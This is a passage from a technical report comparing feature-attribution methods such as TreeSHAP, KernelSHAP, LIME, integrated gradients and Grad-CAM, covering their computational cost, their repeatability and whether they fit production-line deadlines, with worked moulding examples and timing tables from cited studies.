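TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. It works with random forests and gradient-boosting models such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. A decision tree sends each part down a series of splits, such as "melt temperature above 230 °C", until it reaches a leaf, which holds a predicted value. If melt temperature belongs to the coalition, the part's temperature determines the branch. If not, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training examples that went that way.

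Repeating this for each coalition would take about *T* × *L* × 2ᵈ steps for *T* trees with *L* leaves each. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm handles all the coalitions in one pass through each tree. At every split, it records what proportion of the coalitions of each size would continue down each branch. It keeps the sizes separate because the Shapley formula weights them differently. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to calculate how much every input on the path contributes, then adds up the contributions over all the leaves and trees.

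TreeSHAP reduces the computation to about *T* × *L* × *D*² steps, where *D* is the depth of the trees. A forest of 100 trees with a depth of 5 has at most 32 leaves per tree, which gives 100 × 32 × 25 = 80,000 steps. With KernelSHAP, each evaluation of the same forest would go through up to 500 splits, so the 6,400 evaluations for six settings would take up to 3.2 million steps, and the 137,120 evaluations for 690 inputs would take up to 69 million. These comparisons are rough, because the formulas leave out constant factors and some steps take longer than others. TreeSHAP's advantage still grows quickly with the number of inputs, because its formula does not include that number.

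TreeSHAP is exact, and its attributions did not vary across the ten repeated runs. It has two versions, which can give different results for the same prediction when inputs are correlated. The version described above takes its reference from the training examples stored in the tree. The other replaces missing inputs with values from a chosen set of background rows, as KernelSHAP does, so the computation it needs also grows with the number of rows. Correlation between inputs also affects whether an attribution identifies a real cause.

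### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is older than SHAP and also works with any model. It creates many altered copies of the part's data, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies most like the original. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one that uses only a few inputs, and reports its coefficients. With *m* altered copies, LIME needs *m* model evaluations.

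Lundberg and Lee showed that KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with a particular choice of weights. LIME's usual weights instead come from a rule of thumb about how quickly similarity should fall off with distance, so its coefficients are generally not Shapley values and need not add up to the difference being explained.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that only the original part and the copies with one setting replaced have any weight in the moulding example. Replacing packing time lowers the prediction from 10 to 2, replacing melt temperature lowers it to 4, and replacing cooling time changes nothing. A linear model fits these four results perfectly with coefficients of 8, 6 and 0. Each coefficient correctly describes what happens when only that setting goes back to its reference value. But the coefficients add up to 14, while the total difference is only 10, because the interaction of 4 is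 counted once for packing time and again for melt temperature.

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so its explanations also vary between runs. The user must decide how similar a copy has to be to count as local, and that choice can change the coefficients even with an unlimited number of copies.

### Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP

If a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does, gradients can replace most of the repeated model runs on altered inputs. Tree models are unsuitable for gradient methods because their output is constant between jumps, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

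The simplest method calculates the gradients at the part itself, which takes one forward and one backward pass. It fails where an effect levels off. Suppose a longer packing time adds weight at first but makes almost no difference after a while. A part with a long packing time is heavier because of it, but the gradient there is close to zero. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

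Integrated gradients solves this by looking at the whole route from the reference to the part. The program chooses a baseline, which is a single set of reference values, and draws a straight line from it to the part's values, with all the inputs changing together. It calculates the gradients at *k* points along the line, averages them and multiplies each average by the change in that input:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for i between x′ and x

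Here *x* stands for the part's values and *x*′ for the baseline's. With *k* points, the method needs *k* forward and *k* backward passes, and Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 points as the usual range. The exact attributions add up to the difference between the two predictions, so any shortfall means that the program used too few points. For the function above, the true difference is 0.993. Five evenly spaced points give an attribution of 0.953, and 20 points give 0.991.

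The number of passes does not depend on the number of inputs. For the water plant's 690 inputs, using 50 points would take 50 forward and 50 backward passes, compared with 137,120 forward passes for KernelSHAP. Part of the difference comes from using one baseline instead of 40 background rows. Repeating the calculation for all 40 rows would take 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes, which is still far fewer than KernelSHAP needs.

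Integrated gradients does not always give the same result as Shapley values. If the model in the moulding example is 4*a* + 2*b* + 4*ab*, where *a* (packing time) and *b* (melt temperature) run from 0 at the reference to 1 at the part, both methods give 6 and 4. If the last term is 4*a*²*b* instead, every coalition has the same value as before, so the Shapley values do not change. Integrated gradients now gives two thirds of the interaction to packing time and one third to melt temperature, because it depends on the model's predictions between the reference and the part. Letzgus and colleagues warn that the method evaluates the model only along the line between those two points, so it can miss behaviour elsewhere that matters to the prediction.

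GradientSHAP extends integrated gradients to a set of background rows by sampling. For each draw, it picks a random row and a random point on the line between that row and the part, calculates the gradients there, and multiplies them by the differences between the part and the row. It then averages the results over all the draws. *n* draws take *n* forward and *n* backward passes. The attributions vary between runs, as KernelSHAP's do, and they add up to the right total only approximately. More draws bring the result closer to the average of integrated gradients over the background data, which may differ from the Shapley value despite the method's name.

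Other methods need only one forward and one backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the network's output backwards, layer by layer, according to how much each neuron contributed to the next layer. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input. Both methods use rules designed for particular kinds of layers, so someone has to check that the rules suit the network.

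### Grad-CAM

Cameras on a production line often feed images to convolutional neural networks, which check every position in an image for small patterns such as edges and textures. Each convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each show where a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM uses the maps from the last convolutional layer to show which regions of the image supported a classification such as "scratched".

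The program runs the network forwards to get the score for "scratched", then backwards to get the gradient of that score at every position in every map. Each map's weight is its average gradient. The program adds up the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the original image. The calculation takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass, and the same image always gives the same heat map.

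The heat map is less precise than an attribution for each pixel. If the last layer has a 14 × 14 grid and the image is 448 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels, so a hairline crack shows up as a broad patch. Its values do not add up to the score. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging the gradients can produce a map that does not reflect the network's prediction, and that the HiResCAM variant avoids this by skipping the average. Another variant, Score-CAM, uses no gradients but needs a forward pass for each feature map, and there may be hundreds of them.

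A heat map can show an inspector where to look, but not which machine setting caused the scratch, because the settings were not inputs to the model.

### Individual conditional expectation curves

Mehdiyev and Fettke gave production planners individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how a model's prediction changes as one input varies and the others stay the same. The program runs the model at a range of values for the chosen input and plots the predictions. This works with any model and involves no random sampling, so repeating the calculation gives the same curve.

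A curve over *g* values of an input takes *g* evaluations. Curves for six settings with 50 values each would take 300 evaluations, less than a twentieth of the number needed for exact Shapley values with 100 background rows.

A curve could show details that a single attribution leaves out, such as that the predicted weight stops rising after six seconds of packing, or that the part is close to a sharp drop. It also comes closer to answering an operator's usual question, what would happen if a setting changed. In the moulding example, the curve for packing time would rise from 2 at the reference value to 10 at the part's value. That is a change of 8, while the Shapley value assigns 6. An operator who wanted to know the effect of returning only the packing time to its reference value would need the 8.

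Each curve varies only one input, so separate curves cannot show what would happen if two settings changed together. The curves can also include combinations of inputs that the machine never produces.

### How background data changes the answer

An input gets no attribution if the background parts share its value, as in the earlier example of packing pressure. The choice of background can also change the attributions of the other inputs. Suppose the reference in the moulding example has the same packing time as the new part, but its other settings are unchanged. The model predicts 4 for this reference, so melt temperature gets all 6 remaining units. Its attribution rises from 4 to 6 although the model, the part and the reference temperature are the same as before. The whole interaction now counts as an effect of temperature, because the longer packing time is part of the reference.

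Using both references as background rows averages the two results, giving attributions of 3 for packing time, 5 for melt temperature and 0 for cooling time. An operator would see packing time ranked first with one background and melt temperature first with the other two.

The best reference depends on what the operator wants to know. Recent good parts made with the same settings are suitable for investigating why a part differs from its neighbours, while understanding the whole operating range requires a broader set. Letzgus and colleagues recommend choosing a reference that is meaningful for the predicted quantity, and advise against applying methods designed for classification without changing their reference, which is often zero. For a 20-gram part, a reference of zero grams would produce attributions for the full 20 grams, obscuring the 0.1-gram difference that concerns the operator.

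The background for an anomaly detector raises a similar problem. Franco de la Peña and colleagues drew their 500 background rows so that 12.1 percent came from attacks, the same share as in the training data. Their attributions therefore compare an alarm with a mixture of normal and abnormal operation. Explaining how the plant differs from normal would require a background with no attacks.

The computation KernelSHAP needs is proportional to the number of rows, so using fewer is an easy way to save time, but a small set represents the process less well. If the program draws new rows for each explanation, they add a second source of random variation. Some analysts use a single row containing the average of every input. Lundberg and Lee describe this as a simplification that assumes a linear model. The average may also be a condition that never occurs, such as a temperature halfway between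 those of two products.

Methods disagree partly because they differ in such choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They argue that such a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods use the same reference and remove inputs in the same way.

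### Costs and repeatability compared

In the table, *d* is the number of inputs, *b* the number of background rows, *m* the number of sampled coalitions or altered copies, *k* the number of points along a line, *n* the number of random draws, and *g* the number of values on a curve. A pass means one forward and one backward pass. Repeatability assumes the model and the background data stay the same.

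| Method | Model type | Result | Cost of one explanation | Same result every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Any | Attributions that add up | 2ᵈ × *b* evaluations | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Any | Estimated Shapley values | *m* × *b* evaluations | Only if it uses every coalition or a fixed seed |
| TreeSHAP | Decision trees and their combinations | Exact Shapley values | About *T* × *L* × *D*² tree steps | Yes |
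| LIME | Any | Coefficients of a simple local model | *m* evaluations | Only with a fixed seed |
| Integrated gradients | Smooth models, mainly neural networks | Attributions that add up if *k* is large enough | *k* passes | Yes |
| GradientSHAP | Smooth models, mainly neural networks | Attributions that add up approximately | *n* passes | Only with a fixed seed |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional neural networks | Coarse heat map | 1 pass | Yes |
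| ICE curve | Any | Curve for one input | *g* evaluations per input | Yes |

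## How much time does a production line allow, and do standard methods fit?

TreeSHAP can explain a small tree model in a few milliseconds, well within a ten-second moulding cycle. A deep neural network that reads sensor data over time takes longer to explain. A gradient method may take a fraction of a second, while KernelSHAP can take minutes on a small computer. Whether these times are acceptable depends on when someone needs the explanation and how long the other steps between the sensor and the operator take.

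### Deadlines from milliseconds to minutes

Control loops have the tightest deadlines, since one pass can take milliseconds. No operator could read an explanation for each correction at that speed. Basaran and Dressler made the nearest attempt at explaining such fast loops, but they designed their explanations for software that manages a mobile network, not a factory. Its control loops take 10 to 100 milliseconds.

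The next deadline comes from how often sensors report. The water treatment plant that Franco de la Peña and colleagues studied records sensor readings once a second. They consider a method unsuitable for real-time use if it takes more than a second per explanation, because the next reading arrives before it finishes.

A moulding machine allows more time. In the experiments by Muaz and colleagues, a cycle took about ten seconds, of which packing took 1 to 3 seconds and cooling 3.8 to 7.8. A model that uses only the pressures and temperatures from injection and packing could therefore run during cooling, and an explanation could be ready before the machine ejects the part. If the model requires a measurement of the finished part, it can only run later.

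Storage allows even more time. In *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning*, Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda (2026) predicted the temperature of an apple cold room from sensors that reported every 300 seconds.

Engineers also distinguish hard deadlines, which can be catastrophic to miss, from soft ones, where lateness only makes the service worse. *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes explanation methods as too slow for either kind, but that claim is too broad because deadlines range from milliseconds to minutes.

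An operator's deadline for an explanation is usually soft. If the operator of a moulding machine needs the explanation to correct a setting, every ten seconds of delay means one more part made with the old setting. That hardly matters if the fault has lasted all shift, but delay matters more when someone needs the explanation to decide whether to pull a particular part off the conveyor, because it is useless once the part has gone.

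An explanation has a hard deadline only if a safety-critical action must wait for it, and designers can avoid that. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) proposes a network security design, not yet built, in which the controller immediately takes a cautious, reversible action. The explanation is generated in parallel and helps an administrator confirm, extend or reverse the action. A factory could likewise set a suspect part aside at once and explain the decision afterwards.

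### Latency, throughput and slow cases

Latency is how long one explanation takes, while throughput is how many explanations a system completes in a given time. Suppose an explanation takes 12 seconds on a line that makes a part every 10 seconds. A computer that handles one explanation at a time falls two seconds further behind with each part. After 300 parts, or 50 minutes, explanations arrive about ten minutes late. A second computer would clear the backlog, but each explanation would still take 12 seconds.

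Explaining only the parts that a model flags as defective also reduces the workload, but each explanation takes just as long. Defective parts often come one after another, so a queue can build up when the operator most wants an answer.

Individual predictions can take much longer than the average. *An Explainable AI-Based Deep Learning Framework with Spatial and Multi-Head Attention* (Saleh, Konyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on an inspection line at Pirelli's tyre factory in İzmit, Turkey. The system uses a neural network to detect air bubbles between the rubber layers in laser images that show how the tyre's surface deforms under stress. A prediction took 76 milliseconds on average, but individual times ranged from 64 to 137. If an engineer relied on the average to set a limit of 100 milliseconds, some predictions would exceed it.

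Most published timings of explanations are averages. Franco de la Peña and colleagues averaged over 100 stretches of sensor data, and Basaran and Dressler over 100 runs. Averages are adequate for a soft deadline with plenty of spare time, but not for a hard deadline, which even the slowest case must meet.

### Where the time goes

The total wait has seven parts:

- **Collection:** the last sensor reading that the model needs has to arrive.
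- **Preparation:** a program checks the readings, matches them to the right part and puts them into the form the model expects.
- **Prediction:** the model runs once.
- **Attribution:** the explanation method runs.
- **Transmission:** data and results pass between programs or computers.
- **Display:** a screen shows the result.
- **Reading:** the operator notices and understands it.

Timing studies often cover only attribution. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, most measure how long it takes to generate an explanation for a fixed input, model and dataset on specified hardware. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but the operator also has to wait for the other processing steps.

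Taguta and colleagues measured more of the sequence in a working system, which ran for several weeks on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, in a cold room in Stellenbosch, South Africa. A neural network predicted the temperature five minutes ahead. If the prediction fell outside −0.5 to 1 °C, the program calculated an attribution using GradientSHAP with 100 background rows.

A prediction was ready 555 milliseconds after the data reached the computer. Running the network took 228 milliseconds, preparing the data took about 55, and passing a message between two programs on the same computer took the remaining 272 or so. Attribution added 195 milliseconds, about a quarter of the measured total of 750.

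The team had earlier simulated the system and estimated 84 milliseconds from sensor to prediction. The actual time was more than six times as long because the simulation used idealised times for running the software and sending data. Estimates of explanation time based only on the number of model evaluations can be too low for the same reason.

Collecting the sensor data took longer than all the computing, because the system combined readings from two unsynchronised sensors. It stored the temperature and humidity, then waited for the vibration sensor, which usually sent its reading a few seconds later. The 555 milliseconds do not include this wait.

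The longest delays came from breakdowns. Over 24 days, flat batteries, power cuts and lost connections caused five interruptions totalling 79 hours, and the system was available 86 percent of the time. The average latency does not reflect these interruptions, during which the system produced no predictions to explain.

Preparing the data can also be slow. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin, 2025) describes a system built for a steel plant that checks the quality of incoming data before using it. Bayram and colleagues warn that heavy checks can delay a prediction until it is obsolete. Without checks, however, an attribution calculated from a faulty sensor reading may point to the wrong input.

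The time needed to read an explanation is the least documented part. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, gives no figures but notes that plant operators need explanations they can understand quickly, while scientists may be willing to study one at length.

### TreeSHAP for one record and for 5,000

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) gives unusually detailed timings of TreeSHAP. The study used three types of tree model to distinguish attacks from normal traffic on a network of connected devices, with 39 inputs per record. Tolay ran everything on a ten-core, laptop-class Intel processor and explained batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 records.

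| Model | Predicting one record | Explaining one record | Average per record when explaining 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree, depth up to 20 | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms |
| XGBoost, 300 trees, depth up to 8 | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 0.29 ms |
| Random forest, 150 trees, depth up to 20 | 14 ms | 126 ms | 140 ms |

These figures come from network data, but they are still a reasonable guide for factory models of similar size, because TreeSHAP's running time depends on the number and shape of the trees and not on what the inputs represent. Many factory models would be smaller. Tolay trained the trees on five million records, while Muaz and colleagues had only 77 combinations of settings. A tree cannot separate parts with identical inputs, so none of Muaz and colleagues' trees could have more than 77 leaves.

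Explaining one record takes only about an eighth of a second even for the slowest model in the table, a small part of a ten-second cycle. The random forest has half as many trees as XGBoost but takes 38 times as long, probably in large part because its trees are deeper. A developer who expects to explain a model on the line could therefore save more time by limiting tree depth than by buying a faster computer.

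The last column shows why batch averages can mislead. For XGBoost, the average time per record in a batch of 5,000 is 0.29 milliseconds, 11 times lower than the time for a single record, because a large batch spreads the fixed startup time over many records. Parts on a production line arrive one at a time, so none would get its explanation that quickly. At one part every ten seconds, a batch of 5,000 would take almost 14 hours to fill. A batch of ten would reduce the average from 3.3 to 0.95 milliseconds, but the first part would wait 90 seconds for the tenth.

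This effect has no standard correction. For the random forest, the average time per record over 5,000 records was slightly higher than the time for a single record, and for the single tree the two were almost the same. Tolay timed the largest batch only once. Someone buying a system for a line that handles parts individually should ask for timings at a batch size of one, including the slowest time.

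### When a large ratio is harmless

Many studies report how many times longer an explanation takes than a prediction. In Tolay's tests, this ratio for the single decision tree was 25 for one record and 13,026 for a batch of 5,000. The ratio rose because batching cut the prediction time to less than a ten-thousandth of a millisecond per record, while the explanation time per record barely changed. For a single record, the random forest had the lowest ratio of the three models, at 8.9, although its explanations took by far the longest.

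Tolay therefore warns against quoting the ratio without the absolute time. An operator's deadline is measured in seconds, and 25 times a very short prediction time is still short. The same ratio would be a serious problem for a model that takes a second to predict.

A high ratio is also harmless if nothing has to wait for the explanation. *MoFed-Guard* describes a system that detects vehicles sending false data to others on the road. Detection took 5.1 milliseconds, and a SHAP method designed for neural networks took 62.4 milliseconds per explanation, about 12 times as long. The explanations were for audits and for examining events afterwards, so they did not delay detection. They would if both programs shared a processor that was already busy, which is a reason to measure prediction time with explanations switched on.

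### A few milliseconds for six settings

Muaz and colleagues state that SHAP takes "on the order of a few milli-seconds" with six machine settings, which is fast enough to explain every part in a ten-second cycle. They give no more precise timings and do not describe the computer they used.

Their figure is plausible for one of their two models, a neural network with only 12 neurons in its two hidden layers. Running it once takes 84 multiplications. They used a version of SHAP that works with any model and estimates Shapley values from random orders of the inputs. Even an exact calculation with 100 background rows would take 6,400 evaluations, or about 540,000 multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few milliseconds if it processes the evaluations together.

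The figure is less certain for the moulding study's random forest. Tolay's forest took 14 milliseconds per prediction, so a method that called it even once would take longer than a few milliseconds. The moulding study may have used a smaller forest or a faster computer.

The explanation would meet a ten-second deadline either way. Tolay's forest took 19 milliseconds to predict 100 records. If a program called it separately for each of the 64 coalitions of six settings, with 100 background rows each time, the explanation would take about 1.2 seconds. The estimate by Muaz and colleagues could be a hundred times too low and the explanation would still meet that deadline.

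The deadline does not constrain this model, because its only inputs are the six settings, which the operator chooses before the machine makes the part. Twenty parts made with the same settings get the same prediction, and also the same attribution if the background data and random seed stay the same. A program could calculate the explanation once, when the operator enters the settings, and reuse it until someone changes them. Parts need to be explained individually in real time only when the inputs include sensor readings that vary from part to part.

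### Timings for neural networks

Measured times for neural networks vary widely, partly because researchers choose different numbers of samples. Basaran and Dressler ran a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, on a powerful data-centre graphics processor (GPU). A prediction took 5.2 milliseconds, and integrated gradients added 2.8 milliseconds. Based on a separate test outside the live system, SHAP would have added about 15 milliseconds.

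Both methods were fast because they did little sampling. Integrated gradients used only 5 points, and SHAP used only 16 samples, which had made its results unstable. SHAP also gained speed from parallel processing. Running its 16 predictions one after another would have taken about 83 milliseconds, so the GPU must have handled many of them at once.

KernelSHAP with more typical settings is much slower. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested it on the water plant's network, using a desktop computer with a fast gaming GPU. They varied the number of coalitions from 500 to 8,000 and the number of background rows from 10 to 320, so the number of model evaluations ranged from 5,000 to 2.56 million. Many combinations took more than a second per explanation. Larger runs often needed more than the GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory and had to move to the slower main processor, and the largest did not fit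 in the computer's memory either.

The time an explanation takes depends on more than the number of model evaluations. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compares several Shapley methods on the same model, using readings from an electricity transformer. Each method could evaluate the model 50 times. KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds per explanation. WindowSHAP, which treats neighbouring time steps as one input, took 0.53 seconds, and TimeSHAP, another method for sequences, took 2.0 seconds. These timings include grouping the inputs and creating the altered copies, which can evidently take far longer than running the model.

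For images, *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 studies, considers gradient methods such as Grad-CAM efficient enough for inspection in near real time. On the Pirelli line, Grad-CAM took 502 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, more than six times as long as the average prediction. The inspection machine takes eight images of each tyre from different angles, so making their heat maps one after another would take about four seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the predictions. The system could save most of that time by making heat maps only for images in which it finds a bubble.

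### Timings on small computers

Factories often run models on a small computer beside the machine, called an edge device. The slowdown from a GPU to an edge device varies too much between models for a single factor to convert the timings. Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, tested nine versions of large pretrained forecasting models on a data-centre GPU and a Raspberry Pi 5. The models took from 7.6 to more than 30 times as long on the Raspberry Pi, and the largest did not fit in the device's memory. *ExLightNet* reports that a much smaller model, which detects network attacks, took only 3.7 times as long on a Raspberry Pi 4 as on a server.

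Pichler and colleagues did not time attributions, but their measurements help estimate how long attributions would take. Eight of the nine models took at most 1.35 times as long when given up to four times as much data in one call, so most of the time for a small prediction was fixed overhead from calling the model. An explanation program can therefore save time by sending many altered inputs in one call, up to the point where the processor is fully occupied.

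The second finding is unfavorable to attribution. One of the models, TiRex-2, updated a forecast in 14 milliseconds on the GPU and about 120 on the Raspberry Pi, even after a million readings, because it keeps a compact summary of the earlier readings and processes only the new ones. KernelSHAP also replaces earlier readings, which makes the stored summary wrong, so the model has to reprocess the sequence from the first changed reading. With long histories, a full recalculation took minutes on the edge devices, which included two Beckhoff industrial controllers. Multiplying 120 milliseconds by the number of evaluations could therefore greatly underestimate the time KernelSHAP needs.

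*Intelligent defense at the edge*, a survey of attack detection on connected devices, reports that an explanation typically requires the equivalent of 10 to 100 predictions. It found no system in its field that delivered explanations in real time on a device or edge computer. The cold-room system did so for a different task, taking 195 milliseconds per explanation and 228 per prediction. Taguta and colleagues attribute most of both times to software overhead because the processor was almost idle on average. KernelSHAP with default settings needs far more than 100 predictions per explanation.

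### A budget for a ten-second cycle

These measurements allow an estimate of the total wait on a moulding machine. Suppose the operator needs to finish reading the explanation within ten seconds of the end of a cycle, before the machine ejects the next part. The example below compares a small tree model explained with TreeSHAP and a deep time-series model explained with GradientSHAP. The times for collection, display and reading are assumptions.

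| Step | Small tree model | Deep time-series model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 500 ms | 500 ms | Assumed |
| Preparation | 55 ms | 55 ms | Taguta and colleagues |
| Prediction | 0.3 ms | 228 ms | Tolay (tree), Taguta and colleagues (deep) |
| Attribution | 3.3 ms | 195 ms | Tolay (tree), Taguta and colleagues (deep) |
| Transmission | 272 ms | 272 ms | Taguta and colleagues |
| Display | 100 ms | 100 ms | Assumed |
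| Reading | 5,000 ms | 5,000 ms | Assumed |
| **Total** | **5.9 s** | **6.4 s** | |

Both fit, and reading takes up most of the time in each case. The tree figures come from a laptop-class processor, but even if a small edge device were 30 times slower, attribution would take only a tenth of a second. A clearer screen that cut reading from five seconds to four would save about 300 times as much time as eliminating the TreeSHAP calculation.

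Whether the deep model can be explained in time depends on the explanation method. The other steps leave about 3.8 seconds for attribution. KernelSHAP needs 137,120 evaluations of the water plant's network, so it would have to run the model about 36,000 times a second. The Raspberry Pi in the cold room took 228 milliseconds for one prediction, or about four a second. Even if large batches made each evaluation a hundred times faster, the explanation would take more than five minutes, far longer than all the other steps together. A fast GPU might meet the deadline if the calculation fits in its memory.

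An explanation that met the deadline would still come too late to correct a wrong packing pressure for the next part. Six seconds after the previous cycle ended, the machine has normally finished injecting and packing that part and is cooling it. The correction could apply to the following part at the earliest, and only if the operator was at the controls and knew what to change.

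## How can attribution be made faster, and what is given up?

KernelSHAP is too slow for a ten-second cycle on a small computer because it runs the model many times. Developers can run it fewer times by treating several inputs as one, or do most of the computing before production starts. They can also reuse old explanations, ask a question that takes less computing to answer, or explain fewer parts. All of these methods change what the operator receives, but some newer algorithms for tree models produce the same attributions faster.

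### Grouping inputs before the calculation

The water plant's network has 690 inputs, but its operators can't use 690 attributions. They want to know which sensor, valve or pump caused the alarm. The usual solution is to run KernelSHAP on every input and then add up each device's attributions.

ShaTS, a method by Franco de la Peña and colleagues, forms the groups before calculating attributions rather than after. All ten seconds of a device's readings enter or leave a coalition together, so the calculation has 44 participants instead of 690. When a device is absent from a coalition, the program replaces its whole ten-second record with one from the background data. This is also more realistic than replacing a single second, which can create a jump that the device would never make.

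The team also applied the method to readings grouped by second, which gives 10 groups, and by the plant's six treatment stages. They set the number of sampled coalitions to 20 times the number of groups, or 880 for the 44 devices. The six stages have only 64 possible coalitions, so a program can evaluate them all and avoid sampling error.

The test used 11 days of data. During the last four days, 36 cyberattacks interfered with the equipment. The test data included parts of 28 attacks, and the network detected 21 of them. The team knew which device each attack had targeted, so they could average the attributions over the attack and check whether that device ranked first.

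| Result | ShaTS | KernelSHAP, summed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Named the attacked device | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Named the right treatment stage | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Share of importance given to the attacked sensor in one attack on the reverse-osmosis stage | 91.7% | 17.8% |

A strict count of first places in the detailed results gives 13 and 5 for the devices, which hardly affects the comparison. Random guessing would have picked the right stage four or five times, so KernelSHAP's score of 8 is poor.

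Grouping by second also helped show when an attack began or ended. The test data captured the start or end of nine detected attacks. As one attack ended, ShaTS attributed the last alarm almost entirely to the earliest second in the window, the only one that still contained abnormal readings. The summed KernelSHAP values did not show this clearly.

The reason ShaTS did so much better is less clear. KernelSHAP used its default of 3,428 coalitions to estimate 690 values, or about five per value, while ShaTS used at least 20 per value. Some of KernelSHAP's mistakes may be sampling noise that a longer calculation would have reduced. The team did not test this, and a longer calculation would be no use to a plant with a one-second limit anyway.

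### Why longer windows cost little, and what groups hide

ShaTS met the team's one-second limit in most of the settings they tried and never ran out of memory on the graphics card.

They then trained networks on windows of 2 to 60 seconds. KernelSHAP soon exceeded the limit as the window grew, while the time for ShaTS stayed almost constant. Both methods always used 2,000 coalitions and 40 background rows, so the number of model runs did not grow with the window. However, KernelSHAP had to estimate a separate value for every input, 138 for a two-second window and 4,140 for a 60-second one. ShaTS always estimated 44, because a longer window adds readings to each group without adding groups. The longest windows also make KernelSHAP's answer less reliable, since 2,000 coalitions are not enough to determine 4,140 values.

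A small computer would be much slower. At about 2.3 milliseconds per evaluation, the speed assumed earlier for the cold-room Raspberry Pi, explaining an alarm by device would take at least 80 seconds with 880 coalitions and 40 background rows. Explaining it by treatment stage, with 64 coalitions and 20 rows, would take about three seconds, which just fits the 3.8 seconds left for attribution in a ten-second cycle. However, the operator would then learn only which stage to inspect, not which device.

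Grouping inputs hides what each one contributed. A high attribution for a pressure sensor does not show whether the pressure was too high, too low or unsteady, or in which second it mattered. If the early readings raised the alarm score and the later ones lowered it by the same amount, the sensor's attribution could be zero. An engineer can run a second calculation grouped by time, but the two rankings still do not show which sensor mattered at which moment.

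Grouping can also change the attributions of inputs outside the group. Suppose a moulded part gains 0.06 grams only when packing time, melt temperature and cooling time all change. If each setting is treated as a separate input, each gets 0.02 grams. If an engineer groups melt temperature and cooling time as "thermal settings", the group counts as one input, so it and packing time each get 0.03 grams. The attribution for packing time rises by half, although the model and the part are the same.

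Choosing the groups requires someone who knows the equipment. In one attack on a valve in the filtration stage, ShaTS correctly gave that stage 70.8 percent of the importance when it grouped by stage. When it grouped by device, it gave the most importance, 40.7 percent, to a different valve in the same stage. A technician shown only the device-level result would have gone to the wrong valve.

### Training a second network to explain the first

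*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) moves most of the computing to a training phase. It trains a second network, called an explainer, that takes the same inputs as the model and outputs all the attributions in one forward pass.

Training does not require any known Shapley values, which would take too long to calculate for thousands of examples. The program repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training example and a random coalition of its inputs.
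2. Have the explainer estimate an attribution for every input.
3. Add up the estimates for the inputs in the coalition, and compare the sum with the coalition's actual value from the model.
4. Adjust the explainer to make the squared difference smaller.

In the earlier moulding example, an untrained explainer might estimate 5 for packing time, 3 for melt temperature and 2 for cooling time. The estimates for packing time and melt temperature add up to 8, but the model's value for that coalition is 10, so the program adjusts the explainer to reduce the difference. KernelSHAP minimises the same kind of difference but starts again for each part, whereas the explainer learns from all the training examples at once. Jethani and colleagues proved that the explainer would output exact Shapley values given enough data and a flexible enough network.

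In practice the explainer is approximate. On datasets with 12 to 96 inputs, sampling methods needed at least 200 model evaluations to match its accuracy, and standard KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 on three of the four datasets. The time saved was much larger for images:

| Method | Time to explain 1,000 small photographs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 694 minutes |
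| Grad-CAM | 0.38 minutes | None |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 minutes | None |
| KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | None |

KernelSHAP took about 27 seconds per image, so replacing it with the explainer would save enough time to offset the explainer's training after about 1,500 images. That is a little over four hours of production on a line that makes a part every ten seconds. Replacing Grad-CAM would take about two million images to offset the training, or eight months of continuous production. Grad-CAM takes only about 23 milliseconds per image on that hardware, so speed alone is a weak reason to replace it.

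Attribution quality might be a better reason. Jethani and colleagues removed the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly classification accuracy fell. FastSHAP did best on this test, clearly ahead of Grad-CAM on one image dataset and almost level with it on the other. When they kept only the highest-ranked regions, a slower version of KernelSHAP did better than FastSHAP on both datasets.

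The default version of FastSHAP also changes what an attribution means. To save training time, it uses a third network to estimate what the model would predict from the remaining inputs, rather than filling in the missing ones from background rows. An input that the model ignores can then get credit because it carries information about one that the model uses. For instance, if motor power rises whenever the melt is cold, motor power could get an attribution in a model that uses only melt temperature. Jethani and colleagues count this as an advantage, but an engineer checking which sensors a model depends on would find it misleading. FastSHAP can use background rows instead, but training then takes longer.

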